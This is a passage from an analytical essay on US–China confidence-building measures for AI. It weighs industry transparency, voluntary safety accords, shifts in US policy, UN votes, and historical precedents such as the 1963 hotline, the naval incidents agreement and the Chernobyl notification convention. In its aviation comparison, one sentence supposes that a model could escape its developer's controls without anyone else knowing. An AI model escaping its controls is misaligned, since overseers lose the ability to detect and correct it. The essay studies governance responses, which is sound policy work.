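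The claim about legal authority is also too broad. It is true of Britain, but the EU and China have considerable powers, and the United States had a reporting requirement until it dropped it.

Lobbying makes it harder to tell whether governments were unable to act or chose not to. The digital industry spent a reported $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier, and France and Germany worked to weaken the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. In Washington, Trump was due to sign a broader version of the June 2026 order on 21 May but postponed signing. He reportedly did so after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

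Relying on the companies to publish had become less attractive by 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from a group led by Stanford researchers, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Some of the fall came from the 2025 edition's new indicators and its addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The index also covers topics, such as training data, that few proposals for confidence-building measures included.

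Its details are more useful than the average. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and the researchers infer that these companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one. AI21 Labs, a smaller company, raised its score from 25 to 66 in two years, and companies that prepared their own reports did considerably better than others. Disclosure therefore seems to depend heavily on effort. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored only slightly higher than the rest, so gentle official pressure may not increase that effort much.

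### Could companies' own promises fill the gap?

The US government's latest approach is to let the companies supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with four voluntary steps. The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no announced means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

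Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have promised to hire their auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. These audits could produce the kind of evidence a government would want before reassuring a rival. But under the published terms, the findings go to company boards, and the accord contains no promise to inform another country of anything.

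Companies in different countries can sometimes make shared voluntary commitments when their governments do not. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed a common set of safety commitments. They agreed to publish how they would handle severe risks, but did not agree to warn each other's governments.

Self-policing may also have become an excuse for not legislating. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. But the accord is unlikely to have caused the deadlock in Congress, which preceded it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported twelve days before the signing that none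 of the 11 had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had blamed a lack of consensus and Trump's opposition to regulation.

After a series of incidents with AI agents, LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that voluntary company reports were not enough. It called for mandatory reporting and a power to investigate. The power to investigate may be more useful than the reports in relations with a rival such as China, because an official could then tell Beijing what happened without just repeating a company's account.

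### Airliners are private too

Some AI companies' staff helped write the 2023 catalog of CBMs, which makes it hard to argue that the industry would have refused everything on it. The proceedings say that their claims do not represent any contributor's employer, so they show interest among some employees, not a corporate promise. The participants did not settle how a company could report incidents accurately while protecting its intellectual property and its users' privacy. They pointed to methods other industries use, such as removing names from the data, giving it to a trusted third party, or signing nondisclosure agreements.

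Civil aviation is the best evidence that private ownership need not stop governments from making commitments about an industry. Private companies build airliners and often fly them, but under rules that date back to a 1944 convention, a country where a plane crashes must notify the countries where it was registered, designed and built. Those countries may send representatives to the investigation, with advisers from the manufacturer.

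This works even between the United States and China. After a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, American investigators travelled to China with Boeing advisers. Specialists in Washington helped the Chinese recover data from the cockpit voice recorder. The cooperation had limits, since three years later China had still not published a final report, but it continued while the Chinese military was refusing American calls.

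The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare certain activities of private chemical plants and open the plants to international inspectors. The United States and China both joined. The United States needed a new law to meet its obligations, and Congress passed one.

Neither comparison fits AI perfectly. A crashed airliner is impossible to hide, while a developer may be the only one who knows that a model has escaped its controls. Aviation regulators also certify every aircraft type, so they already have engineers who understand the product. But governments got those powers by passing laws and hired those engineers with public money, and they could do the same for AI.

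### Unable or unwilling?

How much weak power over companies mattered depends on the measure.

| Measure | What the government needs from companies | Could Washington and Beijing have got it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Nothing to open the line, but prompt warnings to make full use of it | Yes |
| Promise of human control over nuclear weapons | Nothing | Yes |
| Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft | Almost nothing, since the armed forces operate them | Yes |
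| Notice of training runs | The date and size of each run | The US could until January 2025, and China probably could throughout |
| Incident notices | Fast and complete reports | China probably could, but the US could only in part |
| Shared evaluation results and joint tests | Access to models, test records and skilled staff | China could order it, but the US mostly needed the companies' consent |

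Governments mostly did not adopt the military measures in the CNAS catalog, even though these required very little of companies. The same is true of the AI hotline that Ruhl requested in 2024. The US defence secretary does not need a developer's permission to explain that an American drone has malfunctioned, as long as the armed forces operate it and know what it did.

Notice of training runs is an even better test, because it requires company data that the US government once had the right to demand. The October 2023 order that gave it this right was in force for nearly 15 months, and the Geneva talks with China took place during that time. Neither side's public account of the talks mentions an offer to give such notice. The United States later dropped the reporting requirement, and China never used its own power over developers for this purpose. The two governments that mattered most therefore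 held back more because they were unwilling than because they were unable.

Governments' inability to make commitments for private developers was a more serious obstacle to incident notices and evaluation sharing. A US official who wanted to send the Chinese government a full set of test results in 2026 would have needed consent from companies that regard them as trade secrets, and might also have been bound by the June order's nondisclosure terms. The obstacle was more serious still for countries such as Britain, which could not pass a law requiring access to an American company's records without risking the loss of all access to its models.

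The incident channel of September 2026 is another reason to doubt that governments' weak power over companies had prevented a hotline. The United States and China agreed to it when no federal law required American developers to report an accident. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that such a channel was easily within reach but questioned whether the two sides would use it effectively. Lim and Kok also say that private-sector involvement is missing. Without it, American officials may learn of an AI accident from their Chinese counterparts.

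## Did the 2025 turn in US policy end the chance of agreement?

President Trump revoked the requirement to report large training runs on the day he took office, and within six months his administration had rewritten most of US policy on AI safety. This turn may have ended a real chance of agreement, since the Biden administration had favoured confidence-building measures in principle and might have obtained more of them with more time. If so, we would expect to find the United States and China moving towards a procedure before January 2025 and making no progress afterwards.

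### From January to July 2025

On 23 January 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required his advisers to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's October 2023 order and to write an action plan within 180 days. Agencies had to suspend, revise or withdraw whatever conflicted with the new policy. The order contains no instructions about talks with other countries.

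Vice President Vance explained the policy to foreign leaders at a summit in Paris on 11 February. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), adding that he had come to talk about opportunity. He wanted international rules that would foster AI rather than strangle it. He said the United States did not want to go it alone, but he meant working with friendly countries. Stancy (2025), in *'Deregulatory flavor'*, reported for Fox News that he also cautioned his audience against working with adversaries on AI.

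The United States then refused to sign the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, although about 60 countries signed it, including China. Britain also refused, complaining that the statement was unclear about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported that Vance's speech showed a widening three-way rift over AI.

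On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the mandate set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would still test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess adversaries' AI systems and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Writing for an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, Chris MacKenzie welcomed the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

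The administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in July. Its chapter on diplomacy aims for "an enduring global alliance" built on American technology, "while preventing our adversaries from free-riding on our innovation and investment". One of its headings is "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The plan also criticises those bodies for "burdensome regulations" and "vague 'codes of conduct'", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*. UNIDIR's list of ten options included a code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The plan covers how federal agencies should respond to AI incidents but does not propose notifying Beijing of them.

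### How the turn could stop a measure

The US Political Declaration's process stopped in 2025, possibly because officials could let the second annual meeting lapse without anyone deciding to cancel it. The January order didn't forbid the meeting. The review it required covered actions taken under Biden's October 2023 order, and the State Department had unveiled the Declaration eight months before that order. But a State Department official who wanted to invite the states behind the Declaration in March 2025 would have needed a superior willing to approve the invitation, a month after the vice president had told foreign leaders that he wasn't there to discuss safety.

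The US government also lost staff. Elizabeth Kelly, the safety institute's first director, left in February 2025, and the State Department laid off more than 1,300 employees in July. These losses probably mattered more for working groups and joint tests, which depend on people who know their foreign counterparts, than for a hotline, which needs few staff.

The administration also tended to treat safety as an obstacle to industry. Vance said in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in Fuelle and Lang, 2025, *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*). A telephone line between two governments doesn't slow companies down the way safety rules can. But the proposals still suffered from the association, because many had "AI safety" in the title and had to get past officials who connected those words with regulation or even, in Lutnick's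 statement, with censorship.

Allies may have held back too. In February 2026, just after the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Horowitz and Kahn argued that countries unsure of their standing with Washington find it hard to sign principles that a great power might oppose. They noted that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than at the 2024 summit in Seoul. Mark Tsagas, in The Conversation, has little doubt that the two countries' refusal to sign made others more hesitant.

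It is plausible that the turn in US policy ended the chance of agreement, but the evidence is mostly timing, and some of the timing doesn't fit. The share of attending states that signed had already fallen in Seoul, where the United States did sign. Some allies were also losing interest in safety for their own reasons. Fuelle and Lang note that President Macron called for "innovation and acceleration" at the Paris summit, and that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute days later, nearly four months before the United States renamed its own. Forty-four European chief executives also asked for a delay to the EU's AI Act.

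### The votes at the United Nations

UN votes allow a cleaner comparison, because the General Assembly voted on similar texts a year apart, once under each administration. The Netherlands and South Korea introduced a resolution on military AI in 2024. It encouraged states to cooperate voluntarily and asked the secretary-general to collect their views in a report, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States and China both voted for it on 24 December 2024, and only North Korea and Russia voted against, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024).

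The 2025 resolution went slightly further by arranging informal exchanges in Geneva. This time the United States voted no, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Burundi and Israel, like the United States, had supported the earlier text.

| Resolution | 2024 (for–against–abstaining) | 2025 (for–against–abstaining) | United States | China |
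|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI in general | 159–2–5 | 167–5–5 | For, then against | For in 2024, and neither opposed nor abstained in 2025 |
| Autonomous weapons | 166–3–15 | 164–6–7 | Neither opposed nor abstained in 2024, then against | Abstained both times |
| AI in nuclear command | No resolution | 118–9–44 | Against | Abstained |

The 2024 figures for autonomous weapons come from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

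In the United States' *Explanation of vote*, the American delegation said that the administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", and that the military AI resolution "risks starting down" a path to centralized control. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, explains that the resolution provided for three days of discussion and a written summary. The delegation objected to where such talks might lead, but said it welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN".

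The vote on nuclear command is weaker evidence of a turn, because a Biden administration might well have voted the same way. Britain and France also voted no, although in 2022 they had promised jointly with the United States to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

The votes also count against the idea that allies would not act without Washington. Support for the general resolution rose from 159 states to 167 after the United States switched to opposing it, and Israel was the only close American ally that also voted against it. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare 2026) reports that the exchange took place in Geneva in June 2026. It is easier for a state to vote for a meeting than to sign a summit text that asks it to do something, so Horowitz and Kahn could still be right about the harder cases.

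American distrust of the UN continued into 2026. The Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) reports that in February only the United States and Paraguay voted against a 40-member UN scientific panel on AI. But the administration stayed in some forums. Bruun and colleagues describe American diplomats arguing over definitions at the 2025 expert talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. They say the diplomats at first supported a compromise, based on a Red Cross suggestion, over whether to limit the talks to "lethal" weapons. The talks work by consensus, so the United States could block any result it disliked.

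### What the Biden administration obtained

The workshop hosted by OpenAI and Berkeley published its six measures in August 2023, which left the Biden administration about 17 months to act on them. The administration was fairly successful with broad statements and with allies. In March 2024, for example, the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, though China could have demanded one. More than 120 other states backed the resolution, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024).

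| Subject | Biden, August 2023 to January 2025 | Trump, January 2025 to August 2026 | Trump, September to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official US–China talks on AI | One round, in Geneva | An agreement in May 2026 to start a dialogue | Dialogue announced, and AI discussed by the two presidents |
| US–China statements | Bletchley Park declaration, and human control of nuclear weapons | None on military AI | By the American account, human involvement in military AI decisions |
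| US–China procedure for AI incidents | None | None | Incident channel |
| Notice of training runs or deployments to China | None | None | None |
| Joint model tests with China | None | None | None |
| Political Declaration | First meeting, and plans for three working groups | Process stopped | No revival |
| REAIM summit text | Signed in Seoul | Refused in A Coruña | No summit |
| Government testing body | Safety institute founded, with access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Renamed, with agreements with three more developers | Still operating |

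With China, the Biden administration obtained one meeting and some statements but no procedure, and a turn that came later can't explain why.

A defender of the theory could answer that 17 months is a short time in diplomacy. Suppose, to invent a number, that Biden's policy had a 30% chance each year of producing a US–Chinese procedure on AI. The chance of seeing none in 17 months would then be 0.7^(17/12), or about 60%. If the annual chance had been 80%, the chance of seeing none would have been about 10%. The lack of a procedure is therefore evidence against the idea that agreement was imminent, but it is consistent with a modest chance of agreement.

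Under the same assumption of a 30% chance each year, another 20 months of Biden's policy would have had about a 45% chance of producing a procedure by September 2026. Even if the turn reduced that chance to zero, the two countries would more likely than not have had no procedure by then under his policy too. And 30% may be too high, given how badly the Geneva meeting went.

The turn in US policy explains much better what happened to the Political Declaration, which depended on the United States to organise its meetings. The administration changed in early 2025, while the Chinese military's secrecy and governments' weak power over companies did not change suddenly. The turn is also a reasonable explanation for some of the silence between Washington and Beijing that year, given Jake Sullivan's account that the incoming team had little interest in continuing the dialogue. But nobody knows whether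 Beijing would have accepted an invitation.

### What both administrations wanted

The two administrations had more in common than their rhetoric suggests. Biden's main directive on AI and national security, issued in October 2024, was a memorandum on "Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Trump's January 2025 order has nearly the same phrase in its title. Trump did not replace the Biden memorandum until June 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

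Both administrations also restricted China's access to advanced chips, so Chinese officials who saw American talk of AI safety as a cover for containment had reason to think so under either president. A change of tone in Washington probably mattered less to them than to European diplomats.

Model testing also continued. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The June 2026 executive order made little use of this experience. Tanner and colleagues note that the Treasury and two security agencies lead the order's scheme for early access to models, while CAISI's parent agency is only consulted. This may make results harder to share abroad, because a security agency has more reason to classify them.

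The largest difference was that Biden combined competition with an offer to talk about the risks. For its first year or so, the Trump administration mostly continued to compete without making that offer.

### Deals between leaders

The 2025 turn in US policy did not end the chance of agreement. In September 2026 the Trump administration announced an incident channel with China, something Biden never obtained. Either the administration was never hostile to measures of this kind, or it changed its mind.

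Some evidence supports the first possibility, that Trump's officials objected to rules that many governments write together but not to a deal between two leaders. When the United States explained its 2025 vote, it rejected a role for the UN and welcomed talks elsewhere, which fits this view well. Trump's officials are not alone in doubting the UN's role. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft on governing civilian AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after both the EU and the United States had objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

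But the administration was willing to join many other governments in signing texts that it had organised itself. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories by the following summer. Tanner and colleagues describe a joint statement from June 2026 in which the United States and 34 other countries supported a pro-growth approach to AI. The subject of a text seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of governments behind it.

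The Political Declaration fits this defence least well. It was non-binding, American officials had written it, and the UN had no part in it, so an administration that objected only to multilateral control had no reason to let it lapse. A preference for deals between leaders also does not explain why Trump's officials made no known offer to Beijing on AI incidents in 2025, when they were already negotiating with China over trade. It seems more likely that they gave AI risks a low priority at first and a higher one in 2026.

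A preference for bilateral deals also limits what a measure can do. If the disputed reef is in the South China Sea, Philippine and Vietnamese ships may be nearby as well as Chinese and American ones. A Philippine officer whose decision aid raises a false alarm about Chinese boats can use a channel between Washington and Beijing only by asking the Americans to pass on a message.

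## Did earlier confidence-building measures need a crisis, and how long did they take?

Governments may also have adopted few AI measures because nothing had gone wrong badly enough to make them act. They often put off safety measures until after a disaster, and before 2026 no AI accident had frightened leaders in both Washington and Beijing. If this explains the delay, nearly all earlier confidence-building measures should have followed soon after a crisis.

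Past cases also show roughly how long such measures normally take. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel only three years after the workshop hosted by OpenAI and Berkeley published its list of proposed measures, and three years may not be long by diplomatic standards.

### How a shock changes policy

The political scientist John Kingdon, who introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984, described three streams that mostly run separately: problems that officials notice, proposals that experts have worked out, and politics, including elections and the public mood. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) explains that an issue gets onto a government's agenda when the three meet during a brief "policy window". A focusing event such as a crisis can open the window, and so can people who push a proposal at the right moment.

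Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, even for a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, who studies disaster policy, thought this too broad and argued so again in Birkland (2018). *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out his narrower definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell in advance which events will change anything.

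Suppose the false alarm near the disputed reef had ended with one navy firing on the other and killing 20 sailors. By evening, both presidents would be dealing with a subject that had interested a few specialists. The payoffs in the earlier hotline game would also change. In that game, a government that risked half a point of embarrassment gained by offering only if the chance of acceptance was above one in three. If the deaths make doing nothing worth only 1 point instead of 2, the threshold falls to one in five. If nobody at home would now mock the offer, it is worth making at any chance of acceptance. Officials who had blocked the idea for years would also find it harder to keep blocking it, because leaders make more decisions themselves in an emergency.

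The policy window soon closes, whether because the crisis passes, the problem seems fixed, key people leave, or no single solution emerges, according to a summary of Kingdon's work on Commons Library, a website for campaigners. The last reason favours proposals that somebody has already written.

Many disasters change very little. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of American school shootings, which get enormous attention but seldom lead to new policy because the two sides want opposite things. According to the bookseller Woodslane's description of Birkland's book *After Disaster*, the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law, while the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which did less visible damage, had less concrete results.

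Signé describes research that separates an "agenda window", in which leaders commit to acting, from a later "decision window", in which they adopt a particular measure. The distinction fits AI quite well. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 put AI on leaders' agendas without a disaster, and within a year Biden and Xi had agreed to hold talks. But the release gave them no urgent reason to agree on a procedure.

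### Three agreements that followed a shock

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet leaders negotiated through channels that took hours to deliver a message. According to Ruhl, the Soviet embassy in Washington handed its messages to a telegraph courier, and the ambassador later recalled hoping the man would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. At one point President Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Moscow and had to guess what the Soviet leader meant.

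Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, notes that people had suggested a direct link as early as 1958, without success. The United States formally proposed one on 12 December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, and the two signed the agreement on 20 June. The line began working on 30 August. It required only a teletype connection between the two capitals, kept ready for emergencies.

The American paper of December 1962 had also proposed advance notice of large military manoeuvres. The Soviet Union did not agree to that until 1975, as part of an agreement among 35 states. The Cuban missile crisis had shown that messages between the two governments were too slow, and they fixed that problem. The crisis did much less to bring about agreement on notice of manoeuvres, which dealt with a different problem.

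The naval agreement took longer. In the mid-1960s the Soviet navy began operating far from home, and its ships and American ones harassed each other by shining searchlights, aiming guns and manoeuvring dangerously. On 10 and 11 May 1967, two Soviet destroyers collided with the USS Walker in the Sea of Japan. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested considering whether to let American ships fire in such cases. President Johnson's government instead offered talks in April 1968, according to the historian David Winkler in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). The Soviet government ignored the offer for 31 months, even though one of its aircraft crashed near an American carrier the month after receiving it.

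Nobody is sure why the Soviet government accepted in November 1970. Winkler considers several motives. The government may have wanted to make a friendly gesture after a quarrel over an American general whose plane had strayed into Soviet Armenia. It may also have wanted to protect its merchant ships from American harassment, and to gain prestige for its navy by dealing with the US Navy as an equal. A Soviet captain told an American delegate that his navy had put inexperienced young officers in command of its new missile ships and was worried about their seamanship. Most of these motives are unrelated to the Walker.

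Once both sides wanted an agreement, they negotiated it quickly. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopedia entry, says that naval staffs did so in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. The governments signed it on 25 May 1972, five years after the collisions. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement required captains to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations, and not simulate attacks or shine lights on the other's bridge. It also required notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, and an annual meeting to review incidents, but neither navy had to reveal how its weapons worked.

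The negotiators left out fixed minimum distances between ships because they could not agree on them. The Soviet side wanted these limits, but the Americans refused, partly because the limits would have made it harder to gather intelligence on Soviet ships. The U.S. Naval Institute reported 45 years later that the two countries still disagreed about this.

The fastest of the three agreements followed the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the fallout. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents, published in January 1985. Its members adopted a binding convention at a special session on 26 September, five months after the explosion. It took effect a month later and now has 136 parties, according to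 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

The convention requires a government to notify others of an accident that could send dangerous amounts of radioactive material across a border. As a treaty, it goes further than a CBM, but the notice it requires is much like that proposed for AI. Notice is optional for accidents with nuclear weapons, so even after Chernobyl, governments did not take on a duty to report the failures their armed forces most want to hide.

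### Agreements without a single shock

Four other agreements fit the theory that such measures need a crisis less well. On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an accidents agreement, promising to warn each other about nuclear accidents and certain missile launches that the other side might misread. American bombers carrying nuclear weapons had crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, but the agreement came out of routine arms talks that had begun in November 1969.

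The Helsinki measures of 1975 also took long negotiations. European governments, the United States and Canada began preparatory talks in November 1972 and agreed nearly three years later to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. Soviet-led forces had invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 after exercises that helped them prepare. That shock may have influenced what the diplomats asked for, but it probably delayed the conference.

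The members of the OSCE, the European security organisation, set up a working group on cyber measures in April 2012 and adopted their first set in December 2013, more than six years after the region's most dramatic cyberattack, on Estonia's government and banks. In June 2013, after about two years of discussion, the United States and Russia separately agreed to open lines of communication on cyber issues, including a telephone link between a White House official and Russia's Security Council. They also agreed to send cyber warnings over a link they already used for nuclear notices.

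A thaw in relations seems able to partly replace a crisis as a reason for governments to adopt confidence-building measures. The agreements of 1971, 1972 and 1975 date from détente, when the American and Soviet governments wanted to show that they could cooperate. The U.S. Naval Institute describes the naval agreement as one of nearly a dozen they signed at one summit in Moscow. Leaders who are about to meet want something to sign, and a modest procedure already drafted is convenient. But a thaw isn't essential either, since the OSCE adopted a second set of cyber measures in March 2016, two years after Russia seized Crimea.

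### The case for waiting for an AI crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argued in March 2026 that rapid progress on global AI governance might become possible only when the consequences of inaction became too serious to ignore. Although they did not want a crisis, they urged governments to prepare to make good use of one. Their evidence comes mainly from three cases.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to more international reform than the other crises. It wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets and hit all the major economies, so their governments had similar reasons to cooperate. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to act. The Group of 20 large economies became the main forum for economic policy, an existing body of regulators became the stronger Financial Stability Board, and new international rules required banks to hold more capital. Poorer countries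 had little say in these rules, though the crisis hurt them too.

The second case is WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks. Wilkinson and colleagues found little change at the international level, though they say the attack helped clarify that hospitals should be off limits to cyberattacks. UN experts had already written their norms for cyberspace in 2015, so WannaCry may have strengthened those norms but did not create them.

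COVID-19 counts against any simple version of the theory. It killed more than seven million people according to official figures, and estimates of excess deaths go above 19 million. Yet governments mostly acted separately, argued about where the virus came from, and competed for vaccines. They adopted a Pandemic Agreement only in May 2025, and Wilkinson and colleagues complain that its most important guidance is missing or non-binding. DeLeo and colleagues doubt that the pandemic was a focusing event, because it developed slowly and experts had expected something like it.

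Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if people can see clearly what went wrong and it harms all the major powers about equally. It also helps if the field already has institutions for cooperation and technical experts whom people trust. They recommend drafting agreements in advance, and cite an amendment on refrigerant gases that the United States had ready years before other countries accepted it in 2016.

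These conditions suggest that a military accident would be unlikely to lead to an agreement on military AI. If a faulty program near the reef led one navy to kill the other's sailors, the harm would be one-sided, the cause would be classified, and each government would blame the other. A failure in banking software that hurt both countries would meet the conditions much better, but it would be more likely to produce rules for banks than for uncrewed boats.

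The conditions are not strict requirements, however. The Walker collisions were military and involved a great deal of blame, but the two navies still reached an agreement five years later. The 2001 collision near Hainan fits the pessimistic view better, because the US and Chinese militaries did not agree on rules for such encounters until 2014.

### Triggers and delays

The table summarizes the cases. The last column counts from the earliest proposal or official talks mentioned above, so some rows start from a more advanced stage than others.

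| Measure | Trigger | Earlier proposal or start of talks | Agreement | Time from trigger | Time from proposal or talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Idea raised in 1958 | June 1963 | 8 months | About 5 years |
| Accidents agreement | No single shock | Arms talks, November 1969 | September 1971 | – | 1 year 10 months |
| Incidents at Sea agreement | Walker collisions, May 1967 | US offer, April 1968 | May 1972 | 5 years | 4 years 1 month |
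| Helsinki notice of manoeuvres | No single shock | US paper, December 1962 | August 1975 | – | 12 years 8 months |
| Nuclear accident convention | Chernobyl, April 1986 | IAEA guidelines, January 1985 | September 1986 | 5 months | 1 year 8 months |
| US–Russia cyber lines | No single shock | Talks from 2011 | June 2013 | – | About 2 years |
| First OSCE cyber measures | No single shock | Working group, April 2012 | December 2013 | – | 1 year 7 months |
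| US–China rules for encounters | Hainan collision, April 2001 | Xi's proposal, June 2013 | November 2014 | 13 years 7 months | 1 year 5 months |
| Pandemic Agreement | COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | Joint call by national leaders, March 2021 | May 2025 | 5 years 4 months | 4 years 2 months |
| International rules after WannaCry | Attack of May 2017 | UN norms of 2015 | No major new agreement | – | – |
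| US–China AI incident channel | Disputed | Workshop list, August 2023 | September 2026 | Disputed | 3 years 1 month |

A crisis was not necessary, since four of the nine earlier agreements had no single trigger. But the only two agreements that came within a year of a shock were the two for which the shock had exposed the exact problem they addressed. Witherspoon and colleagues write that the superpowers did not seriously try to reduce nuclear risks until the Cuban missile crisis had brought them to the edge of war. The first measure between two rivals may be the hardest to agree on, and a crisis may matter most for that one.

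### Cases chosen because they succeeded

The famous examples make crises seem more likely to produce agreements than they are. People remember the Cuban missile crisis for the hotline and Chernobyl for the treaty on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents, but few study near-collisions that led to no agreement. Three Mile Island was also a frightening nuclear accident, yet governments did not adopt the notification treaty until after Chernobyl, seven years later.

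Rivals also have so many crises that an agreement will usually follow one by chance. If serious US–Soviet crises happened at random, once every three years on average, the chance of at least one in the five years before any given date would be about 81%. So the timing of the naval agreement, five years after the Walker collisions, is very weak evidence that the collisions caused it. The hotline is a better example of a crisis leading to an agreement, because it followed one within eight months, and the chance of that happening at random would be only about 20%.

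Even when a government acts very soon after a crisis, the crisis may not be the cause. On the evening of 9 November 1970, the British aircraft carrier Ark Royal collided with a Soviet destroyer, and some of the Soviet crew died. The next day Moscow accepted the American offer of naval talks. Winkler rejects a connection between the two events because no government bureaucracy reacts that quickly, although the dates alone make this look like the clearest case of a shock in the table.

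Several alarming AI incidents also came before the September 2026 agreement, but the timing alone doesn't prove that they caused it.

### Is three years too short?

The table also supports the view that the AI proposals had not failed and governments were taking a normal amount of time. By August 2026 the workshop's list was three years old. Governments had taken five years to act on the idea of a hotline, four on the naval offer, and more than twelve on notice of manoeuvres. Someone judging the 1962 American paper after three years would have counted one success, the hotline, and might have called notice of manoeuvres a failure.

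Five of the nine earlier agreements took less than three years, but four of those five rows count from official talks or a leader's proposal. The AI row counts from a document by outside experts, and the officials who could act on it began talks much later. The AI channel took 28 months from the first official talks, in Geneva in May 2024. That is longer than most of the earlier agreements took from a similar point, even though a channel is simpler to agree on than the Helsinki measures.

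The table also omits proposals that governments never adopted, so it overstates how often proposals succeed. If each of the workshop's six measures had a five in nine chance of adoption within three years, as in the table, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that the United States and China would adopt none of them would be less than 1%. Now suppose that for every agreement in the table, another proposal was never adopted. The chance of adoption for each measure falls to five in eighteen, and the chance of seeing none adopted rises to about 14%. It would be higher still without independence, since the same two governments decide on all six. It is therefore not very surprising that none has been adopted after three years, but some may never be, like the Soviet request for fixed distances between ships.

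Normal delay is a weaker explanation for the CNAS catalog, which was more than five years old by September 2026. It doesn't explain why the US Political Declaration process stopped after it had started working.

It also explains little about what causes a delay. The naval agreement took 18 days to negotiate, but for most of the five years, one government or the other was not interested. Similarly, the two governments announced the AI channel four months after Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue. Neither measure needed years of work, so the question is why the governments did not want them sooner.

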